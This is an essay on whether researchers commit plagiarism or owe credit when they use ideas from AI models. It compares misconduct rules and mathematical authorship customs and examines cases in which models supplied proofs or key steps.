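# Plagiarism, credit and responsibility when researchers use AI-generated ideas

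## Plagiarism, authorship and acknowledgement, and what changes when the source is an AI

Plagiarism is the presentation of someone else's words, ideas or results as one's own. Universities, funders and journals treat it as a serious offence, but they wrote most of their rules on the assumption that the source was a person. Researchers now also get ideas from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can supply references, missing steps in arguments and, in mathematics and theoretical computer science, complete proofs. Some researchers describe this help in their papers, while others publish without mentioning it.

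Whether researchers who don't disclose that an idea came from an AI commit plagiarism, and who is responsible for the missing credit, depends partly on how the rules are worded and partly on what credit is for.

### Authorship, acknowledgement and citation

Research papers give credit in three ways, each with a different meaning. Authorship carries the most weight. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets out one of the more detailed tests for it in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. Under this test, an author must have contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work or to its data, drafted the paper or revised it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to answer for the accuracy and integrity of the whole. Listing someone as an author therefore means that they did a good part of the intellectual work and will answer for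 it. Journals refuse to list an AI as an author because it cannot answer for the work.

Mathematicians use a looser test for authorship. The European Mathematical Society's *Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2025) requires that every co-author contribute significantly and that everyone who does so be a co-author. The American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines (2005, last revised 2022) also require that every significant contributor be offered authorship. Neither society specifies how much counts as significant, so a single lemma might qualify if the rest of the paper depends on it.

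Acknowledgement covers people whose help falls short of authorship and who bear no responsibility for the result. A typical note thanks a colleague for a useful conversation or for spotting a gap. ICMJE wants authors to specify what each helper did, and advises editors to require the helper's written permission, because readers may take the thanks to mean that the helper endorses the conclusions.

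A citation points to a work and needs nobody's permission. The American Mathematical Society supports citation because it gives creators recognition, on which their careers may depend, and tells other mathematicians when, where and sometimes how an idea entered the subject. The duty to cite also covers unpublished material, websites and announced results. *The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds a more practical reason. In its hypothetical example, Smith publishes a paper in 1975, García finds a subtle error in it in 1978, and Müller repairs the error in 1981. If an author uses Smith's idea without citing her, readers can't follow it to García's objection and Müller's repair, and somebody will have to rediscover both.

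### What the rules count as plagiarism

*Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), issued by the US Department of Health and Human Services, sets the misconduct rules for biomedical and behavioural research that the US Public Health Service supports. Institutions must apply this version to allegations they receive on or after 1 January 2026. It defines plagiarism as "the appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words" done "without giving appropriate credit". Because the definition includes ideas, using another person's idea without appropriate credit is plagiarism even if the wording is new.

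The words "another person's" are hard to apply to AI. HHS defines a person as any individual, corporation, partnership, institution or other legal entity. A language model is none of these, so on a plain reading, a researcher who takes an idea from a model has not taken it from another person. A complainant could argue that the model's ideas belong to its developer, the company or laboratory that trained it, which usually is a legal entity. But that argument assumes that whatever a model writes is its developer's own idea, and HHS's definitions do not include that assumption.

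HHS also excludes "authorship or credit disputes" from its definition of plagiarism, including disputes among former collaborators who took part jointly in a research project. Oddly, this means that the more a model's part in a project resembles a collaborator's, the more a complaint about its missing credit resembles the disputes HHS excludes.

Even a clear case of taking someone's idea is not automatically misconduct. The institution must show that the researcher departed significantly from the accepted practices of the research community and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Recklessness means indifference to a known risk, which could matter for a researcher who knows that models repeat other people's ideas without naming them but never checks. The wording of the rule may also not settle how it applies to AI. Borghi (2026), in *August 21, 2026*, a newsletter on research policy,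 listed AI guidance from the Office of Research Integrity, the HHS office that oversees these cases, among that week's news.

Few disputes over theorems would fall under a biomedical rule, but the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds mathematics, has its own rule. NSF's *45 CFR 689* (2002) has the same core definition, including the words "another person's". The text in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 45. Public Welfare § 45.689.1 Definitions* (2025) expressly covers mathematics and, unlike the HHS text, has no clause that excludes credit disputes from the definition. A footnote in *NSF Strategies to Prevent Plagiarism* (2022) gives some evidence that "another person" is meant literally. It explains that reusing one's own work is not plagiarism because the material does not come from another person.

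British institutions use somewhat broader categories of research misconduct. The UK Research Integrity Office's *Code of Practice for Research* (2025) recommends a definition of plagiarism from a national agreement, the Concordat to Support Research Integrity: "using other people's ideas, intellectual property or work (written or otherwise)" and doing so "without acknowledgement or permission". This definition, too, requires the source to be other people. But the same passage lists misrepresentation as a separate form of misconduct, which includes "inappropriate claims to authorship or attribution of work". A researcher who passes off a model's proof as her own might therefore be committing misrepresentation but not plagiarism. Intent, or something close to it, matters in Britain too. The UK Research Integrity Office's *What is research misconduct?* describes misconduct as behaviour that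 deliberately or recklessly falls short of the expected standards.

The mathematical societies' rules on plagiarism come closest to covering someone talking to a chatbot. The American Mathematical Society defines plagiarism as the "knowing presentation of another person's mathematical discovery as one's own". The European Mathematical Society forbids authors to publish as their own any results they learned from others, including in conversation. A chat with a model is a conversation in the everyday sense, but it is less clear whether the model is one of the "others". The European society's code suggests that it isn't, because the society addresses AI in a separate clause, where it asks authors to declare which automated tools they used and how.

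According to Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing*, Mohammad Hosseini and the bioethicist David Resnik argue that AI tools rephrase text so easily that verbatim copying is becoming less of a worry than the taking of ideas, which remains serious. They want misconduct rules changed to state that a person can commit plagiarism while using such a tool. This would protect the people whose ideas a model passes on, but not the model itself.

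### How a model answers, and where the sources go

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, the developer's software feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), measures the error, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. In a simplified picture, with one shift for each of N documents, the result is

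θ(final) = θ(start) + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N

where θ stands for all the parameters together and each Δ is the shift that one document caused. The finished model contains only the total. Nobody can read the separate terms off a sum, and in this one each shift also depends on the shifts before it. If Smith's paper was in the training data, it survives as one small term with no label on it.

To produce an answer, the model uses these parameters and the conversation so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. This process doesn't look up any documents, so the answer has no source attached. The model generates references from memory in the same way, so they can be wrong or name papers that do not exist. The UK Research Integrity Office tells researchers to verify such references by hand.

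Earp and colleagues distinguish three ways Smith's idea might reach a user. The user may have supplied it by pasting in Smith's article or a paper that cites her, in which case failing to credit her is ordinary carelessness. The system may have retrieved it through a web search or database query, in which case it can be traced to Smith, at least in theory, and a good tool would show the source. Or the idea may come from the model's parameters, in which case it may be impossible for anyone involved to trace it to her.

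In this last situation, Smith's paper may not have influenced the answer at all. Earp and colleagues describe a spectrum of influence. At one end, a text as common as the Bible influences a model so strongly that the model may reproduce passages word for word. In the middle, a well-known paper in a small field probably contributed something to an answer that contains its central idea. At the other end, the model might have produced an obscure paper's idea even if the paper had never been written. Current models can also work through a problem at length before they reply, so a trick in an answer may be recalled, combined from several memories or newly derived, and the user cannot tell which from the text.

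In *GenAI and the Future of Research Writing*, Angelov argues that everything a model writes is plagiarism under the British definition, because developers gathered human writing without consent or attribution. In his view, adding plausible references afterwards cannot fix this. His complaint about consent may well be fair, but his reading of the definition seems too broad. It makes the tool the offender, though the definition comes from a code that addresses researchers and the organisations they work for. It also counts every influence as a use, so anyone who wrote a line of routine algebra would owe credit to everyone who had ever written a similar one. Earp and colleagues are more careful, and grant that much of what models produce is generic or too far removed from any identifiable source for anyone to have a claim on it.

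### Four cases

Four versions of one story make the possibilities easier to distinguish. A researcher trying to prove a theorem is stuck on a lemma, a smaller statement that the main proof needs, because her estimate is slightly too weak. She describes the difficulty to a model.

1. The named paper. The model tells her that a certain published paper contains the trick she needs. She finds the paper, reads it and uses the trick.
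2. The hidden paper. The model gives her the trick without a source. A published paper does contain it, but she has never seen that paper.
3. The new trick. The model gives her a trick that neither she nor anyone else can find in earlier work.
4. The whole proof. The model proves the lemma and then the theorem. She checks the argument and writes it up.

When the model names a paper, existing citation habits mostly suffice. The researcher cites the paper, as she would if a librarian had handed it to her. The only open question is whether she should also mention that the model found it.

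The hidden paper is harder because she owes a citation without knowing it. The European Mathematical Society expects authors to check carefully whether their results are new, and to correct missing attributions when they come to light. The American Mathematical Society adds that not knowing about widely disseminated results is no basis for claiming independence. She therefore has a poor excuse if the trick is in a standard textbook and the model did not mention it, but a diligent search might still miss an obscure paper that uses different terminology. Once she learns of the earlier paper, she should cite it because it came first, and it hardly matters for the citation whether the model reproduced the trick from its training data or derived it afresh. That difference matters more for deciding whether anyone took the idea from its author.

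The new trick seems to have no human source. But "no known source" means only that a search found none, and searches can miss things, so the new trick may turn out to come from a hidden paper once somebody recognises it. Until then, definitions of plagiarism that require another person's idea are hard to apply.

In the last case, authorship is also in question. She can meet ICMJE's demand for accountability by checking every line and taking responsibility for it. Whether she has also made a substantial contribution depends on what she did. She may have found the question or steered the model through several failed attempts, or she may have just typed in a problem from a list. Earp and colleagues point out that much of the intellectual labour in using a model can lie in the prompts. The finished paper may not show any of this, but the transcript would, since it records her prompts, the model's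 answers and any drafts she uploaded.

### Who might be wronged

If she publishes and never mentions the model, there are three candidates for the injured party.

The model has the least obvious claim to acknowledgement. Academic credit builds reputation, which helps people get jobs, promotions and grants, none of which a model receives. Whether a model has other interests that a missing acknowledgement could harm is an open philosophical question. Earp and colleagues hold that a language model is not a moral agent and that blaming one makes no sense, but this does not settle the question, because people can wrong an infant even though an infant can't be blamed for anything. None of the rules above depends on the model having a claim.

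The human whose idea the model passed on has a much stronger case. Earp and colleagues distinguish two wrongs in unintentional copying. One person gets credit she hasn't earned, and another doesn't get credit she deserves. Smith suffers the second wrong in the hidden-paper case, and she loses the same recognition whether or not anyone meant her harm. She would also suffer it in the named-paper case if the researcher used the trick without citing her paper.

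The first wrong harms readers and rivals. A hiring committee that reads the paper may credit its author with ingenuity she did not show. A competitor who spent a year on the same lemma, or who openly reported a model's help with a similar one, looks weaker by comparison. This can happen in all four cases, though with the named paper there is little to be misled about. The US rule partly reflects the same concern. HHS counts near-verbatim copying as plagiarism when it "materially misleads the reader regarding the contributions of the author", but the copied text must come from another's work. Teachers have gone further. The University of Bristol's *Plagiarism* expressly includes work that an AI created, and calls its use cheating. That rule applies when a student presents the text as her own, even if no human source loses anything.

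The two human complaints need different remedies. If a researcher names the model but misses Smith, she has been honest with her readers, but Smith still goes without credit. Citing Smith fixes that, though she may still give readers a false picture of her own part if she leaves out the model.

Ideas also pass from researchers to developers. Someone who pastes an unpublished draft into a chat gives the developer a copy, and the developer's terms and the user's settings determine whether the company may train later models on it. The UK Research Integrity Office advises researchers to read those terms, and the European Mathematical Society tells referees not to upload manuscripts to external services unless the manuscripts are already public. If a later model learned a trick from such a chat and gave it to a stranger, a literature search would not find the source, because it was a private conversation.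 If the developer's own staff published the trick, the US rule would be awkward to apply. HHS counts a corporation as a person whose ideas others can take, but it defines the respondent, the party who faces the allegation, as an individual, so the complaint would have to name members of staff. HHS would also have no authority over the case unless the research had a connection to Public Health Service funding.

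## The case for treating a model's ideas like a student's or an advisor's

Suppose the researcher whose estimate was too weak had taken her lemma to a graduate student, and he had found the trick. If she knowingly published it as her own, the American Mathematical Society would call that plagiarism, which it says can occur with any type of work, "whether written or oral". Now suppose she had been just as stuck and a chatbot had given her the same trick. The argument for treating the two cases alike goes roughly as follows.

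1. A researcher who publishes a step that a student gave her, and keeps quiet about it, does something wrong.
2. Part of the wrong is that she lets readers believe she found the step herself.
3. Readers form the same false belief if the step came from a model.
4. So keeping quiet about the model is also wrong, at least in part.

The words "at least in part" matter because she also took something from the student, and it is doubtful that anyone can take credit from a model in the same sense. Readers' beliefs would be irrelevant if credit existed only to reward whoever earned it. But the American Mathematical Society gives another reason for crediting even unpublished material, which is that knowing whether something is true is valuable "however it is obtained". The Society wrote that before chatbots could do research, so the text can't settle the matter, but its reason does not depend on who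 supplied the idea.

Mathematicians made the comparison early, mostly to describe how capable the models were. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Terence Tao once likened them to "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" research assistants, and suggests that this description may already be out of date. To draw conclusions about credit from the comparison, one has to decide whether the model is the student or the advisor, because mathematicians credit the two quite differently.

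### What advisors and co-authors can expect

Advisors in mathematics often contribute to their students' work without becoming coauthors. *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015), a set of American Mathematical Society statements that explains the field's habits to outsiders, describes joint publication of thesis work as uncommon "even when the advisor makes a substantial contribution". Advisors also give students problems that the advisors could often have solved and published themselves. The Society treats this as a real sacrifice, and as one reason why mathematicians without tenure seldom take PhD students. Mathematicians without tenure made up 16% of the tenure-eligible faculty in doctoral departments, but at most 3% of the advisors of people who got their PhDs between mid-2003 and mid-2004.

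A student can be the sole author of a paper that depends on an advisor's hint, and nobody thinks worse of him for it, but he shouldn't conceal that he had an advisor. A thesis normally names its advisor, and hiring committees ask that advisor for a letter, so readers know that the student had help and can allow for it. The custom of leaving advisors off papers works because readers already know about them, but they can't tell which papers relied on a chatbot unless the authors say so.

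Co-authors have a different custom. Mathematicians traditionally list authors alphabetically and attach no special meaning to coming first. In its companion statement on joint research, the American Mathematical Society explains that in most areas of mathematics the ideas in a joint paper "cannot be attributed to the individuals separately", because they grow out of long discussions among everyone involved. A conversation with a model also goes back and forth, but its ideas may be easier to separate because the transcript shows who first wrote down a formula. Two people at a blackboard rarely leave such a record. A prompt may still contain half of the idea that the model then states in full, but an author who kept the transcript can at least describe what happened.

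### The human as advisor and the model as student

In this version, the human picks the problem, suggests where to look and rejects bad attempts, and the model proves the theorem. If the model were a person, it would customarily be named as the author, and the human would be thanked in the acknowledgments.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, reaches much the same conclusion about the human in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026). He imagines a mathematician who solves a major problem in a long exchange with a model. The mathematician gives useful guidance, but the model does all the technical work and has the main ideas. Gowers doesn't think we would regard this as a major achievement of the mathematician.

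He had just experienced a smaller version of this himself. For a set A of k whole numbers, write hA for the set of all sums of h elements of A, with repetition allowed. Different choices of A give hA different sizes, and the question, which builds on one from the number theorist Mel Nathanson, was how large the numbers in A must be for every possible size to occur. The methods of Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, gave a bound that grew exponentially with k, because his sets contained geometric series 1, m, m², and so on. Rajagopal needed these series to provide many pairs of the form x and mx, with few other coincidences between short sums. ChatGPT replaced them with numbers u₁, …, u_r that have no such coincidences, together with m·u₁, …, m·u_r. This gives about half as many useful pairs, but for fixed h the numbers grow only polynomially with k.

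Rajagopal wrote that he would have been "very proud" to find this idea after a week or two, and the model took less than an hour. Gowers judged that the result would make a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis and said his own mathematical input was zero. He thought it pointless to send the result to a journal, since nobody needed credit for it except Rajagopal, who had created the framework. Yet he told his readers what ChatGPT had done, with timings to the second. These positions are consistent, because someone can believe that nobody deserves a reward for a result and still tell people where it came from.

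Rajagopal came closest to being the advisor. He had supplied the method, and he asked, with Gowers relaying the messages, whether smaller sets with the same properties existed.

*Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a case in which you are writing a paper with a student by email. You both put in equal effort, so you will both be authors. Then you discover that the student was mostly pasting your emails into ChatGPT and sending you the replies. Fortnow thinks the student should be removed as an author, but that it would feel strange to publish the paper as yours alone.

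Both reactions seem right. The student contributed few ideas or none, so he has no claim to authorship. But learning that ChatGPT produced half of the ideas doesn't make them yours. If you delete his name and add nothing, you claim about twice as much credit as you would have before you found out. If he had been forwarding your emails to his roommate, the roommate would replace him as an author. Journals won't accept a model as an author, so the nearest honest substitute is a sole-author paper that plainly states what ChatGPT contributed. This is probably the best argument for the analogy, because it starts from a division of credit that everyone accepts and changes only the identity of the helper.

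Sometimes the human does even less than an advisor would. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its model Claude had improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function linked to the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros behave as the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. According to Scientific American, the model tried 650 ideas that failed, while the people in charge did little more than tell it to "keep going". An advisor who only offered encouragement would not expect to be an author. Anthropic referred to "Claude's paper" and said two of its mathematicians had validated the proof and restated it concisely for experts.

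### Two authors who did not find the algorithm

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps, and for decades nobody could lower either exponent. Computer scientists came to assume it was impossible and built a theory of hardness on that assumption. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) disproved the assumption by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

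The author line has only their two names, but they state on the first page that Claude "discovered the algorithm", that they then worked to simplify, strengthen and extend it, and that they take full responsibility for the paper. According to a section at the end, an Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed the algorithm, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. Anthropic showed it to the two authors in September 2026 under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation.

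They also list who did what. The central algorithm is essentially the one they received, with a different presentation and different numerical parameters. Anthropic had also given them a new reduction, an argument that turns one problem into another, but they used published reductions instead. They derived their own version that answers queries one at a time, and showed that it refutes parts of another family of conjectures. Few papers by human co-authors include this much detail, because mathematicians usually consider such a list impossible or pointless.

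The author line looks odd by the custom for advisors and students. Alman and Vassilevska Williams neither set the task nor found the original algorithm, and the employee who set the task is unnamed. But they wrote the paper and added results of their own. Among humans, the people who write a paper are usually the people who found its theorem, so readers assume that the named authors did both. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used the first page to correct that assumption.

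They also mention in a footnote that they had earlier tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. Vassilevska Williams had worked on one such attempt with her PhD student Shyan Akmal, who wrote it up in notes that were left untouched from March 2023. After seeing Claude's algorithm, she gave those notes and two published papers to two publicly available Claude models and asked them to refute the further conjectures. Both did so in under half an hour, and a second prompt produced a fast algorithm for the problem to which 3SUM and shortest paths reduce. Without the notes, each model failed in all three of its attempts.

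In that experiment the humans were fully advisors, because their hint decided the outcome. The experiment was small, with one run per model with the notes, and she already knew which of the published papers to attach. It doesn't change who found the algorithm the first time, since nothing indicates that the internal model had seen the notes. But it suggests that a capable model with the right hint can finish what its human advisors left undone, and that a reader who saw only the finished proof couldn't tell there had been a hint.

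The first-page statement had limited reach. In mid-October 2026, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gave a shorter argument with weaker exponents. Its introduction calls the matrix algorithm the "main innovation" of Alman and Vassilevska Williams and credits them with the central idea, without mentioning Claude. That credit has some basis, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams had made earlier attempts, and it follows the normal practice of attributing a paper's ideas to its authors.

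Karingula and Lovett are open about their own use of AI. A paragraph headed "AI methodology" describes a swarm of AI agents that explored proof strategies, and repeated work with ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding system, on the argument and its presentation. Under "Acknowledgements", they thank Vassilevska Williams for her comments. They would also have thanked a student who had explored proof strategies for them, or listed the student as an author. They instead describe the software's work as part of their methods, in rather more detail than most students' contributions receive.

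### The model as advisor

Suppose a human researcher does most of the work, gets stuck, and receives a hint. By custom, she can be the sole author even if the hint was substantial, but she must acknowledge it.

Aaronson (2025), in *The QMA Singularity*, describes such a hint. Scott Aaronson and Freek Witteveen were proving a limit on how far one can reduce the error in a type of quantum proof. They had a matrix E(θ) that changed with a parameter θ, and they needed to show that its largest eigenvalue could not spend long extremely close to 1. Aaronson asked GPT-5. Its first answer, after five minutes, was wrong, and he explained why. After a few more rounds, within half an hour, it suggested looking at

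Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = Σᵢ 1/(1 − λᵢ(θ))

where the λᵢ(θ) are the eigenvalues. If one of them comes close to 1, its term becomes enormous, so the sum registers exactly what they wanted to control. The sum is also a ratio of two polynomials of limited degree, which restricts how it can behave as θ varies. The two authors could easily check without AI that the suggestion worked.

When Aaronson announced his paper with Witteveen, he said that he had never before published one where AI supplied a crucial step in proving the main theorem. If a student had given him the idea, he said, he "would've called it clever". He was also fairly sure that he and Witteveen could have solved the problem themselves in a week or two. Researchers could say the same about many of their advisors' hints, and they still thank the advisor, so this is a weak reason not to credit the model.

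A reader named Phillip Harris then suggested in the comments that the determinant of I − E would work better. In a note added at the top of the post, Aaronson named Harris, gave his function, and said that it seemed to simplify the argument and solve one of the paper's open problems. Aaronson thus treated a stranger's suggestion and a model's in nearly the same way. Other readers recognised that GPT-5's function was related to known tools, including the Stieltjes transform. A human advisor could probably have said where the trick came from, but Aaronson could only guess that GPT-5 might have seen something like it in training.

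Another commenter found it disheartening to see AI tools compared with graduate students and asked Aaronson to remove the comparison. He instead changed "grad student" to "grad student or colleague". "Colleague" may be more accurate, because the roles in a conversation like this can change from one message to the next. Aaronson corrected the model's mistakes as he might have corrected a student's, and then got the kind of help from it that students get from advisors.

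They did so on a larger scale in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his letter. Alpöge writes in the first person that he discovered the proof "working with Claude". He says that he had the two of them combine two ideas from a simpler "toy setting" and guided them to the analogous situation for the real problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He gives one example out of what he says were tens. The proof links a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected that line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

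The proof consists of 175,187 files of Lean code, so its closest equivalent to an author line is Alpöge's letter. Rubinstein (2026), who ran his own checks of the code, puts both names in his title, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had divided the credit more playfully in July, when he used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for suggesting the problem and his "other close friend fable" for working on it during the World Cup final. It was a joke, but it followed the custom of thanking the person who suggested the problem.

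Gowers's verdict on the mathematician who only guides may not apply to Alpöge's proof, since by his own account Alpöge also brought together the ideas that set the approach. Whether those count among the main ideas is a question for number theorists, who can discuss it only because he said which parts were his. If he had published the files without comment, they would have had to guess, and many would have given him too much credit. His account should also be read with his employer in mind. Most authors are tempted to understate a model's part, but he works for the company that sells the model, so he has some reason to overstate it.

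### Where a model differs from a student

A student who isn't credited may lose a job over it. Because a model has no career, one of the American Mathematical Society's two reasons for attribution, the benefit to the creator, does not apply, and the most serious part of the wrong is absent. A vague or late acknowledgement is therefore forgivable when the helper was a model, but much less so when it was a student.

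The Society's other reason, that mathematicians should know how ideas arose, still applies to models. Mathematicians already credit people who have died and no longer have careers to advance. Gowers, for example, names Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, as one of two people behind a fact that Gowers's first experiment relied on. Mathematicians would hardly drop Erdős's name if they learned that he had never cared about his reputation, so protecting it can't be their only reason for crediting him. Knowing that a model was involved also helps readers judge how hard a result was to get. Gowers thinks that contributing to mathematics will soon mean proving something that models can't prove, at least on their own. If authors hide which results took a public model an hour, nobody can tell what models can and can't prove, and an advisor may give a new student a problem that isn't worth two years of work.

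Disclosure matters more for students, because a PhD certifies what one person can do. In *Statement on AI usage for PhD students*, Rivera (2026) requires the doctoral students he supervises at Purdue University to tell him whether and how they use AI, at their meetings or in anything they send him. They owe their advisor this disclosure whether or not models have interests.

A student can also agree to be left out, as advisors in effect do all the time, and then has no complaint. A model can't agree or object in a way that would settle the matter. This makes less difference than it might seem, because a helper's consent doesn't make the omission fair to readers. Someone who buys an essay is still cheating, even though the person who wrote it agreed. A model is easier to acknowledge than a person in one respect. ICMJE worries that readers may think the people thanked in a paper endorse it,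 but few readers would think that of a chatbot.

The analogy fails most clearly on responsibility for errors. A student can defend his lemma at a seminar and withdraw it if it turns out to be false. Fortnow quotes the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose position most publishers follow, that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". That is a good reason not to list a model as an author, but no reason to leave it out of the paper. If anything, readers who know which lemma came from a model know what to check most carefully. Computer checking weakens this reason for disclosure, since a proof that Lean has accepted is correct whoever wrote it. Anthropic had the main results of the 3SUM paper certified in Lean, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams still explained where the algorithm came from.

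The most awkward difference is that companies sell these models for exactly this purpose and do not usually expect a mention in the paper. Payment may well settle what the customer owes the company, but it does not make the customer the person who had the idea. A student who bought a proof from a classmate would still be misleading his examiners. Fortnow makes a similar distinction. He agrees with OpenAI's decision to list only itself as the author of its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, which it wrote with an internal model. Once a company has released a model, he thinks, its makers no longer need to be authors, even if a single prompt solved the problem. But the researcher should still disclose what the model did.

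When a product is widely used, though, readers start to take its use for granted. The comparison with a student has no good equivalent for this, because nobody assumes that a paper had uncredited students behind it. If nearly everyone comes to use models for routine algebra, readers will assume that an author did too, and she won't mislead anyone by not mentioning it. In September 2025 a single function from GPT-5 was news, but Aaronson predicted that thousands of similar examples would soon follow, and readers may well come to expect that much help in any paper. They are much less likely to expect that a model found the whole proof, so an author who leaves that out will mislead them for longer.

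## The case for treating a model as a tool, like a search engine

Readers have long assumed that researchers use search engines. Nearly every mathematician looks for earlier work online and cites the papers they find without mentioning the search engine. In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, a guide for young mathematicians, Etingof (2026) notes that it would be easy to list Google as a reference, but nobody does. He wants people to cite the original works because this shows readers the scope of the literature and gives the authors some credit.

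If a language model is a tool like a search engine, a researcher who leaves it out of her paper does nothing unusual. The strongest argument for this view is that the ideas come from people. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models are not intelligent agents, but give people access to what others have created, as print and Internet search do. On this account, a useful answer owes its value to the people whose work went into the model and to the user who knew what to ask. The researcher should cite those people and put her own name on the paper, which leaves nobody else to credit. Thanking the model could even do harm, because if an idea was Smith's, readers who see ChatGPT thanked for it may think they know where it came from and look no further.

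The way researchers use models day to day also supports treating them as tools. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes using models to look for references, explain unfamiliar mathematics, write code, find counterexamples and attempt proofs. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't count their agreement as confirmation, because models tend to make the same mistakes. He wants people to keep auditing even reliable systems, since an update might change how they perform. Laboratories treat their instruments in roughly the same way. *The Social Proof*, which reports interviews with thirty mathematicians in 2025, found mostly modest uses: finding literature, drafting code and LaTeX, and occasionally proving a technical lemma. Few readers would feel misled if a paper didn't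 mention this kind of help.

But Idrissi also sees no reason to let a model prove a minor lemma but not the main theorem. He is writing about which uses are acceptable, not about credit. Still, if no natural line separates the lemma from the theorem, an author who doesn't mention the model's role in the lemma because it is only a tool could leave out its role in the theorem for the same reason.

### The four-colour theorem

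Mathematicians have already given a machine a large part in a famous proof without making it an author. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved it in 1976. They supposed that some map needed a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. They then drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed two things:

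- The smallest such map must contain at least one arrangement on the list.
- It cannot contain any of them, because one could replace the arrangement with something simpler, colour the smaller map with four colours, and turn that into a colouring of the original.

These two points contradict each other, so no such map exists. Appel and Haken argued the first largely by hand, while the second took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

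Appel and Haken did not list the computer as an author of their proof of the four-color theorem. They did list John Koch, a graduate student who had worked on the programs, as a third author on the part that dealt with the computer checks. Mathematicians argued for years about whether a proof that nobody could check by hand was a proof at all, but they never seriously debated whether the computer deserved credit.

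The four-colour proof is a good precedent, but it covers less than it seems to. The strategy was decades old, and Appel and Haken had chosen the test that the computer applied to each arrangement. The computer did an enormous amount of work but didn't supply the idea. GPT-5 did supply the idea when it suggested a function to Aaronson, who then checked it. The difference isn't absolute, because Appel and Haken later wrote that one of their programs had begun to combine the tricks they had given it in cleverer ways than they would have tried, though they at least knew what those tricks were.

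Appel and Haken didn't list the computer as an author of their proof of the four-colour theorem, but they did disclose that they had used it. They could hardly have hidden this, since the computer's output was part of the proof. Their example therefore supports leaving a machine off the author line, but not concealing its use.

### Does a model become a tool when its developer releases it?

On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow ties authorship to whether a model has been released. He compares OpenAI's author line on the unit distance paper with that of a Higgs boson paper, which has only "ATLAS Collaboration" at the top and nearly three thousand names at the end. In this comparison, the people who built an internal model are like those who built the detector. The model "becomes a tool" once the company releases it, and its makers then have no more claim to authorship than a microscope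 manufacturer has to a biologist's paper.

It's hard to see why a model's release should change who did the thinking, since its parameters may be the same the day before and the day after. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving gradient descent, a method for minimising a function by repeatedly moving downhill with step size η. A recent paper had studied when the successive drops in the function's value never get larger. For convex functions with smoothness constant L, its first version proved that η ≤ 1/L is sufficient and that nothing above 1.75/L can work. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gave this version to GPT-5 Pro, which took under 18 minutes to prove that η ≤ 1.5/L is sufficient. Human researchers had meanwhile reached the optimal 1.75/L in the paper's second version. OpenAI's internal models,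 which could run for a few hours, also derived 1.75/L without being given the paper.

Suppose nobody had known either bound. Under Fortnow's rule, OpenAI would be the author of the stronger result, and a subscriber could be the author of the weaker one. Once OpenAI released the stronger model, a subscriber who typed in the same question and got the same proof could be the author of the stronger result too, though he would have done no more of the mathematics than OpenAI's staff had.

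Before a model's release, only the company can run it, and its staff choose the problem and decide whether to publish the answer. After release, the company may not know that a customer has used the model to prove a theorem. These changes are good reasons to leave the developer off the author line of the customer's paper, but they don't make the customer the source of the idea. Fortnow doesn't suggest that they do, since he still wants the model's role disclosed.

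He would not list the mathematicians whose work went into the training data either, "even if we could", because authors cite the work they rely on. That is fair when the author knows which work the model relied on, but often she doesn't.

The rule also doesn't clearly cover people outside the company who write up an internal model's result. Alman and Vassilevska Williams did this for the 3SUM algorithm, and Anthropic is not an author of their paper. Fortnow imagines an AI mathematician that reads papers and writes its own without any prompts, and concludes that the author is whoever built it. If a tool's output must always have a human author, some authors will have contributed nothing to the mathematics, and readers will learn from their names only whom to hold responsible.

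### Subtracting what the tool can do

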